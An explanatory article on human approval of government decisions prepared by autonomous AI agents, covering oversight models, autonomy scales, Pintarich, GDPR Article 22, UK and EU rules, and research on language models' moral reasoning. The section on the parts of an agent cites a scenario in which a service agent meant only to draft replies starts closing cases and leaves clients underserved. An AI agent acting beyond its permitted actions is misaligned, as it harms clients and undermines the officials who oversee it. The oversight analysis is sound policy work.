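# Human authorisation of government decisions prepared by autonomous AI agents

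## What is a human authorisation step, and what do AI agents change about it?

A human authorisation step is a point in a procedure where an action cannot proceed until a person with the authority to permit it does so. Government offices used these steps long before they had computers. To make a payment, for example, a caseworker assembles a file and writes a recommendation, an official with the legal or delegated power to approve it (the authorising official) signs, and a clerk releases the money. The signature identifies someone who can answer for the action. Requiring it also gives a second person the chance to notice a mistake before it affects anyone.

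An AI agent, a system built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and acts through software tools, can take over most of the work around that signature. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* contrasts it with generative AI, which may describe what to do but leaves someone else to do it. A human caseworker takes hours to prepare a file that an official signs in minutes. An agent may also prepare the file in minutes, which makes the official's reading the slowest part of the procedure and the obvious place to save time.

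In an invented case, a 17-year-old applies to a city housing office for emergency housing support on a Friday afternoon. The rules require a signed statement from a parent or guardian that the applicant cannot live at home, and the applicant has not supplied one. An authorising official may make an exception for someone who cannot reasonably obtain the document. The office's AI agent reads the application, retrieves school and social-services records, finds a youth worker's note that describes violence at home, and recommends an exception. The same records include a line about the applicant's two-week stay at an aunt's flat in the spring. If the official approves, the agent books a room and issues the first payment.

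### The parts of an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the parts of an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The central part is the model, usually a large language model, which reasons and plans. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier interactions or outside sources. Tools are software functions that let the agent read and change other systems, for example by searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. IMDA also includes the controls around these parts, such as requirements for human approval, restrictions on access and automatic filters.

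The parts work in a loop, which the Australian Government's guidance on agentic AI describes as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting. In the housing case, the model reads its instructions and the application, then produces a request to search the school records. A tool runs the search and returns the result, which the model reads before producing its next request. The loop continues until the model produces a recommendation. A conventional benefits program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent may work out some or all of its steps as it goes. Most organisations combine the two, according to IMDA.

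A mistake early in the loop can spread. If the search returns the record of another pupil with the same name, every later step is based on the wrong child's record.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can read any file to diagnose a software fault, but cannot change files, has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, with a person approving each step, has a large action-space but little autonomy.

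Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy need not rise with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day with nobody watching.

This matters for authorisation because an approval requirement limits an agent's autonomy but does not change its action-space. The housing agent still has its payment tool, so it could make a payment without approval if the requirement fails. Removing the tool would prevent this. The Government of Canada therefore advises departments to limit agents to reading and drafting where possible, and to add the power to send or update only for the specific step that needs it.

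An agent's action-space can still be wider than its designers think. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative scenarios, a service agent is meant only to draft replies and route cases, but the ticketing system automatically marks a case as closed after certain replies. During a surge in demand, the agent starts closing cases, and some clients get incomplete service.

### Four things people call "the decision"

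The word "decision" covers finding the facts, recommending an outcome, authorising it and executing it. In the housing case, the agent finds the facts and recommends the exception, the official authorises it, and the agent executes it by booking the room.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes a similar division between acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The model treats choosing an action and settling on it as one function. In government it helps to separate the two, because the power to permit an action belongs to a particular office-holder, whoever or whatever proposed it.

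An official who holds that power still does not control what the file appears to show. Suppose the agent's summary mentions the youth worker's note but leaves out the aunt. The official reads what looks like a complete case for an exception, and signs. Had the summary included the aunt's flat, the same official might have rung the aunt first, even though every sentence in both summaries is true. The recommendation itself probably also influences the official, because departing from it requires an explanation and following it does not.

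Canadian federal policy already treats this kind of preparation as part of the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies a decision as partially automated when a system gives an officer a summary, score, assessment or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final choice. Purely clerical checks, such as whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, are excluded. If the housing case arose in a federal department, flagging the missing statement would probably count as clerical, but recommending that the office excuse it would not.

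The British asylum system has tested software that prepares the facts while an official decides. In 2024 the Home Office piloted a tool that uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The tool is much simpler than an agent, since it does not plan or carry out actions, but it is used at the fact-finding stage. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. A sample check found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool, and no one interviewed for the evaluation thought that a summary had influenced a decision.

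That is weak reassurance, partly because people cannot reliably report what has influenced them. More importantly, technical specialists read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show how officials would handle a bad one. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which some users said reduced the time saved.

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, are much more critical in an opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their central objection, that the summariser and a companion tool for searching country policy "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". Unlike an index, which points an official to the evidence, new text can stand in for the evidence and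 may leave out a crucial fact. The opinion does not measure how often this happens. Alsherif (2026), in *Saving time, risking lives*, an article for the same group, reported in January 2026 that decision-makers were already using the search tool and that the Home Office would roll out the summariser that month.

### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

Officials often describe human oversight in terms of a loop, and the Australian Government distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves sensitive actions beforehand, such as payments, entitlements or mass notifications. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can pause or override it. With a human out of the loop, people are involved only through periodic audits and samples of completed actions.

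These arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Only a human in the loop provides an authorisation step, because the housing agent waits, and the applicant has no room, until the person approves the booking. With a human on the loop, the booking goes through unless somebody stops it in time. An auditor might discover the aunt three weeks later, when the office can correct its records and change its instructions but cannot undo the stay.

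Approving an agent is also different from approving what it does. The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance on agents that staff configure for themselves says that a manager or responsible officer should give written approval before anyone uses such an agent. That approval covers the tool and does not show that anyone has looked at a particular applicant's file. The guidance separately says that agents must not make critical decisions without human expert insight.

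People also move between these arrangements without announcing it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users tend to move from in the loop to on the loop: they stop approving each action and let the agent run, though they also interrupt it more often. The finding may not carry over to officials, because people using a coding agent can usually test the result and try again. Still, it suggests that an office that starts with careful approvals should not assume it will keep them.

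### Canada's levels and Singapore's modes

Governments have also tried to rate autonomy on a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

The Government of Canada uses four levels and illustrates them with the scheduling of a meeting. IMDA describes four modes of human involvement, citing Feng and colleagues. In "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. In "agent and human collaborate", the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time. In "agent operates, human approves", the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. In "agent operates, human observes", the agent needs no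 approval, though somebody may audit its actions later.

The two scales match only roughly:

| Canada's level | What happens in the meeting example | Closest mode in Singapore | What a person must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations | Agent proposes, human operates | Carry out the action |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The system proposes a time and drafts the invitation | Agent proposes, human operates (or agent and human collaborate, if only significant steps need approval) | Approve the draft |
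| 3. High autonomy | The system schedules the meeting, logs what it did and notifies the user | Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, beyond the original instruction |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | The system reschedules within set limits and escalates exceptions | Agent operates, human approves | Deal with the exceptions |

Canada and Singapore put the top two rows of autonomy in opposite orders, because Canada ranks its levels by how much the system does and how well it adapts, while Singapore ranks its modes by how rarely a person has to act. A Canadian level 4 system can therefore keep an authorisation step that a level 3 system lacks. At level 3, the housing agent would book the room and notify the official. At level 4, it might handle complete applications alone but refer the one with the missing statement to a person, who would decide this applicant's case.

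Other scales add to the confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, and level 3 means the AI is a "collaborator" on one and the user is a "consultant" on another. A level number alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an official approves anything. It is safer to ask which actions wait for a person's approval and what that person sees before deciding.

### Speed against protection

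The Government of Canada recommends a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action would send, publish, approve, spend or update a record, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. The housing exception clearly needs such a step. Review becomes more difficult when it has to be repeated for one file after another.

If the agent prepares 40 such files a day, the official cannot check them all properly. Each check takes half an hour, because the official has to open the original records, notice the aunt and perhaps telephone the youth worker. Forty files would take 20 hours, nearly the full working day of three officials, and the delay would leave some applicants without a room over the weekend. At three minutes a file, one official can clear the list in two hours, but has time only to read the agent's summary and not to find out what it omits. The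 office bought the agent for speed and kept the official for protection, and it loses much of one or the other depending on how long the official spends on each file.

Officials can use a summary to save time and still review the evidence at length. The Home Office figures imply that reviewing a transcript took roughly 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. These times are for decision-makers and do not appear to include the work of the specialists who screened every summary first. An office that dropped the screening to save money would be running a different system from the one measured.

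Singapore's IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale". It warns that constant requests for approval tire reviewers and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Government of Canada tells departments to plan how much oversight they will need, who will pay for it and how they will deal with reviewers' fatigue.

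The official could spend half an hour on each doubtful file and three minutes on each of the rest, but somebody has to pick out the doubtful ones. The Canadian guide lists automatically escalating ambiguous or borderline files as a useful task for an agent. Feng and colleagues treat it as an open question whether an agent can reliably tell which of its actions need approval. If the housing agent overlooks the aunt, it will probably also fail to mark the file as doubtful, and the official will spend only three minutes on it.

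## When does the law require a human decision?

The law may require the housing office to keep the official's approval, however slow the reviews become. A requirement that a person decide can come from the public law that gives officials their powers, from data protection law, or from newer rules written for AI. These rules apply at the same time, so an office that complies with one can still breach another.

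### Delegation and discretion

A statute usually gives a power to the holder of a particular office, such as a minister or a commissioner of taxation. One person cannot decide thousands of cases, so the law lets others act in that person's place. If the statute allows it, the office-holder can delegate the power in writing to a class of officials. In the United Kingdom, civil servants can generally use a minister's powers in the minister's name without a written delegation, under a principle the Court of Appeal set out in the *Carltona* case in 1943.

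Both routes end with a human official. An AI agent holds no office, so a delegation written for officials probably does not cover it. A legislature can change this by permitting software to decide. For example, section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 allows computer programs to make decisions that are treated as the agency's own.

Many powers also leave the official a choice, which lawyers call discretion. The housing official may excuse the missing statement but does not have to. Courts in common-law countries expect an official with discretion to consider the individual case. They can set a decision aside if the official applied a fixed policy without listening to the applicant, or did what somebody else wanted. An official who accepts every recommendation from an AI agent is open to much the same complaint, even if the official has the authority to decide and signs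 each decision.

In Germany, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement in the matter. A German office could therefore automate decisions to charge a fixed fee, if legislation permits it, but not decisions on exceptions like the one in the housing case.

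### *Pintarich*: a letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that a tax official had sent without reading. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to do so to the Deputy Commissioner. The official, Mr Celantano, worked in Hobart and had authority to use that power in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

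After speaking to Pintarich and his accountant, Celantano keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it from another location. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included interest, if it was paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part. Pintarich asked the court to overturn that later decision, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel interest when it sent the letter and could not use it again.

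Pintarich lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax, and he wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel so large a sum.

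The majority took this two-part description from *Semunigus*, a refugee case about when a decision becomes final, and accepted that it might not suit every issue. They also accepted that the outcome could seem unfair and could leave people unsure whether to rely on official letters, but said the circumstances were unusual and unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, and Pintarich had no warning of a mistake. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, receives back with an error, and signs without checking. The agency could not disown that letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He added that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact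 of the past", and doubted that such cases would stay rare.

Agents strengthen his argument on that last point. An office can check a template's wording once, but an agent may compose new wording for every applicant, and any of those letters could depart from what the official meant. The majority's test still prevailed. Pintarich also argued that the letter had created a contract and that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but the court refused to hear these arguments because he raised them late. Someone who raised them from the start might do better.

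The requirement for a human mind worked against Pintarich, because it released the tax office from a letter that he had borrowed money to comply with. A housing applicant could be in the same position if an official approved two weeks in a room but the agent sent a letter promising six months. On the majority's reasoning, nobody would have decided on six months, so the applicant might not be able to hold the office to it.

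An official who spends three minutes on the agent's summary and approves the exception has still reached a conclusion about it, however poor the reasons, so the majority's test would probably count the approval as a decision. The applicant or anyone else with standing to challenge it would have to argue instead that the official ignored something relevant or failed to exercise the discretion.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

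While public law focuses on the official's power, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) focuses on the person affected. It covers private companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

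Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely", which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by a barristers' chambers, describes as a long-standing concern. If any human participation were enough, an organisation could escape Article 22 by paying somebody to press a button. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines of 2018. In their view, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are influential but do not bind the courts.

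The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated a score that predicted how likely a person was to repay a debt. A lender received a poor score for an applicant, OQ, and refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

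The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted, because OQ could not then use the rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, 2024).

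An agent's recommendation can have the same role as the score. If the housing officials follow it in almost every case and rarely open the records behind it, the recommendation is arguably the decision, and Article 22 still applies even though they sign it. The office would then need a legal basis for automated decisions, which in most public services means a law authorising them.

The comparison is not exact, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and part of the court's reasoning concerned information that only one of them held. A housing office that runs its own agent is responsible for both the recommendation and the approval, so the applicant has one body to question. The concern about who actually decides still applies, because a review that almost never changes the recommendation is a weak reason to treat the official who signs as the decision-maker.

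A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Suppose officials change 30 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations, which gives an override rate (the share of all proposals that reviewers reject or change) of 3%. The officials reviewed the work very well if those 30 were the agent's only mistakes, but poorly if it made 100 mistakes and they noticed only 30. The CJEU set no percentage, and an office defending its procedure would need evidence of what its officials read and how they reached their conclusions.

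### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Section 80 has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (automated evaluation of a person's behaviour, circumstances or characteristics).

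The consequences are milder than in the EU. According to the UK's data protection regulator, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the Act moves the law "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may generally make a significant decision about someone without human involvement, but it must then tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply after the decision, so they don't require a person to authorise it.

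Stricter rules cover sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. A decision that relies even partly on such information cannot be solely automated unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the individual has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. The second is that a contract or the law provides for the decision and there is a substantial public interest in processing the data. The housing agent reads school and social-services records, which may well mention an applicant's health, so the office would probably need to meet one of these conditions before it could remove the official from the decision.

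Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, subject to its approval, that specify whether particular cases meet the test. The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An official who pressed an approve button without looking would satisfy the intelligence services' test but might not satisfy the general one.

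The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) started to explain the general test in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In the chapter *What is ADM?* (2026), the regulator tells organisations to ask whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether a person is meaningfully involved. It wants them to consider these questions together, because an organisation that mistakes which step is the decision may put its human check in the wrong place.

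One of the draft's examples is a hospital system that predicts how urgent each patient's case is and triages patients accordingly. Without meaningful human involvement, the triage is itself an automated decision, even though doctors will see the patients later. The same could be true of the housing agent if it put doubtful applications at the back of Friday's queue. Even if an official carefully approved every file on Monday, the delayed applicants would have spent the weekend without a room. According to the draft, an effect may be significant for a child when it would not be for an adult.

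Under the regulator's older guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers should weigh the recommendation against all the available information, have real influence over the outcome, and have the authority and competence to go against the system. These requirements resemble the EU authorities' position, and the housing official who reads only the agent's summary would struggle to meet them.

None of this guidance has the force of the Act, and the newest part is not final. The ICO's consultation on the draft (2026) closed on 29 May. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November on online advertising, the ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a code of practice. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is expected to take effect no earlier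 than 2027. Courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases, which would give it more weight than ordinary guidance.

The regulator asked separately for evidence about agents in October and November 2026 and set out its current expectations, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises. It expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. It lists human approval of high-risk actions among "emerging approaches", not as a fixed requirement. The regulator had earlier advised organisations to work out when an agent may make a decision about someone or only contribute to one, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Guidance on agents should follow in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*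 (Malcolm, 2026), a post by one of the regulator's executive directors.

Complying with data protection law does not give a public body the legal power to automate a decision. A UK council could meet every condition in Articles 22A to 22D and still lack the authority to let software exercise a discretion that Parliament gave to its officials.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. The companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to:

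- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A system that awarded benefits by itself might comply if a trained person monitored it and could intervene. The article requires authorisation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it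 would be disproportionate.

A system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment can sometimes fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people. The housing agent uses personal records to evaluate an applicant's circumstances, which would probably count as profiling and keep the agent in the high-risk category.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and will continue to apply after those dates.

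### Canada's directive and the US memorandum

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets out most directly when a person must decide. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal government, issued it for federal departments and last amended it in June 2025. Before using a system to make or support an administrative decision, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces an impact level from I to IV. The level reflects the possible effect on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and how long it would last. These levels are separate from the four levels of autonomy in the Canadian guide to agents.

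A system may decide cases at levels I and II without a person's direct involvement. Level I effects are slight, brief and easy to reverse, and level II effects are moderate and probably reversible. A person must make the final decision at level III, where the effects are serious and difficult to reverse, and at level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. A wrong refusal of emergency housing could send a 17-year-old back to a violent home, so a federal department with such a program might well have to rate it at level III.

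The directive specifies who makes the final decision more clearly than how carefully that person must review the file. An official could meet its central requirement by reading only the agent's summary before approving each file. Departments must also train their staff and monitor results, which may help, but it is much easier to verify that an official approved a decision than to verify how carefully they reviewed it.

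In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises the agencies for the president, issued it in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The effects it lists include those on access to housing and government services. Like the CJEU's "draws strongly", "principal basis" can cover a recommendation that a person formally approves.

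Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum has no equivalent of Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision above a certain impact level.

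Departments and agencies must follow the Canadian and US documents, but these are instructions within government, not statutes, and they do not cover cities, provinces or states. Someone harmed by a breach would usually need a separate legal ground to succeed in court, such as that the decision was unreasonable or unfair.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Legal standing | What triggers the duty | What the person must be able to do | What remedy follows |
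|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public law on delegation and discretion | Binding law; details vary by country | A statute gives a power to an office-holder | Hold valid authority and consider the individual case | A court can set the decision aside; under *Pintarich*, there may be no decision to enforce |
| GDPR Article 22 | Binding in the EU; the authorities' guidelines are not | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | Change the outcome after considering all the relevant data, according to the guidelines | Human intervention and a right to contest, or the safeguards in the authorising law; complaint to a regulator or court |
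| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Binding since 5 February 2026; the regulator's new guidance is still a draft | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part, which the Act does not define | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Use of a high-risk system | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | An explanation of certain decisions; complaint to the authority that supervises the market |
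| Canada's directive | Mandatory for federal departments, but not a statute | Use of a system to make or support an administrative decision | Make the final decision at impact levels III and IV | An explanation and information about how to challenge the decision; review by a court on ordinary grounds |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Mandatory for federal agencies, but not a statute | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Oversee and intervene in a way that suits the use | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate; the agency must stop a non-compliant use unless it has a waiver |

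## How well do agents reason about circumstances and ethics?

When an agent has already weighed an applicant's circumstances and written a recommendation, the official needs to know how far to trust that work.

### What the agent has to work out

In the housing case, the agent retrieves the rule about the signed statement, finds the exception for applicants who cannot reasonably obtain one, and compares the exception with the records. The youth worker's note supports an exception, but it is unclear whether the applicant has asked anyone for the statement, whether anyone else has legal authority to sign it, and whether the aunt's flat is still available.

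The agent also has to identify the conflicting interests. The applicant needs somewhere safe to sleep tonight and may not want the office to contact the family. Other applicants need the same rooms. Ringing the parents might establish whether they would sign, but it might reveal to a violent parent where their child has gone. Finally, the agent recommends an action and gives reasons.

An official can check the rule and its exception in minutes by opening the text. Missing facts are harder to check, because the file may contain no sign of them. Two sensible officials could also weigh the interests differently. The best recommendation may fall between approval and refusal. For example, the office could book a room for the weekend based on the youth worker's note and ring the aunt on Monday.

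### How models score on moral reasoning

Most tests of moral judgement in language models score the model's verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning instead, which is closer to what an official needs from an agent. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might give credit for mentioning a particular person who could be harmed, or for explaining why one duty outweighs another. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it is an agent that has to act.

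The researchers ran 14 models on half of the dilemmas and used another model to judge whether the written reasoning met each criterion. On average, the reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 52.7% of those about identifying the relevant considerations and 47.9% about weighing considerations against each other. Part of the gap arises because a model can avoid harmful advice by leaving it out, but has to write something to show how it weighed two interests.

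These percentages are easy to misread because even good answers fall well short of full marks. Experts' careful answers of about 500 words averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on the benchmark's weighted scale, where 1 is perfect. The judging model's grades also differed from those of human graders on some criteria.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher. But a new model's improvement in mathematics or programming gives an office little reason to expect this, because *MoReBench* scores had almost no correlation with results on popular tests of those skills. The largest model in a family was also often not the best.

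The housing agent's job is also harder in one respect, because it has to find the important facts in school and social-services records. The dilemmas average 195 words, and whoever wrote them had already selected the facts. If the agent overlooks the aunt in the records, it cannot take her flat into account.

### Persuasive advice

A model's advice can sound as good as an expert's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. The comparison covered 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release. The 187 participants, who included MBA students and a panel of clergy and academics, did not know which advice came from which source.

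Participants who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful. Others saw both answers side by side and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to establish a preference.

An answer can win this kind of comparison because it is well written. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing the source, and GPT-4's were rated higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's columns to imitate, but they still measured how useful the advice seemed and had no independent way to check whether it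 was right.

Matching Appiah would not establish that either. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole moral theories, as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out. A reader of the column can also follow any advice that seems wise, whereas a housing official has to apply the housing rules.

### Consistent advice

An agency should treat similar applicants alike, so a recommendation should not depend on how somebody phrases the request. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. They gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative US sample of 285 people. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually preferred doing nothing to acting, which psychologists call omission bias, and their preference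 was stronger than people's.

A second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both wordings, which reversed their advice, while people's choices stayed fairly stable. For example, the housing official might ask the agent, "Should we excuse the missing statement?" while a colleague asks, "Should we insist on the statement?" If the agent answers "no" to both, it is advising the official to refuse the applicant and the colleague to make an exception.

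A third experiment found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. To find the cause, the researchers compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version its developer had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the version without that tuning did not. Training a model to be a pleasant chatbot may therefore have made its advice worse.

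Those models are now old, but later work has found similar problems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four somewhat newer models, keeping the moral conflict constant and changing how the narrator presented it. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, where an official is most likely to want help. Narrators who tried to justify themselves often received more blame. If the same happens with case files, two applicants in identical situations could receive different recommendations because one explained their situation badly.

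*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even a trivial change, relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' answers.

Developers can train some of this inconsistency away, but the judgements do not necessarily improve. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to keep its position when researchers reordered the material. When both parties to a dispute told the story in turn, the model still sided with whoever was telling it about as often as before the training (44.0%, down from 45.3%). On a test of identifying the moral of a fable, which has a correct answer, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that forcing models to stay within a single moral theory lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage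 points.

### Advice that is right for the agency

An agent could misapply the law even if it persuaded every official in the housing office and gave the same recommendation every time. For example, it might always treat a relative's spare room as suitable accommodation, although the rules require the office to check that the room is available and safe.

An agent might also discriminate. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas, varying people's protected attributes (the characteristics that discrimination law covers, such as race or sex). These attributes affected every model's choices, and the direction of the effect depended on the model and the dilemma. A public body bound by equality law cannot accept this, even if each recommendation sounds reasonable.

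A correct recommendation can also rest on the wrong grounds. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in a *Nature* paper that current tests do not prove moral competence, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. They define moral competence as giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose the housing agent recommends an exception because the application is articulate, and the youth worker's note would have justified the same result. That applicant gets the right outcome, but another applicant with an equally serious note and a poorly written application may not.

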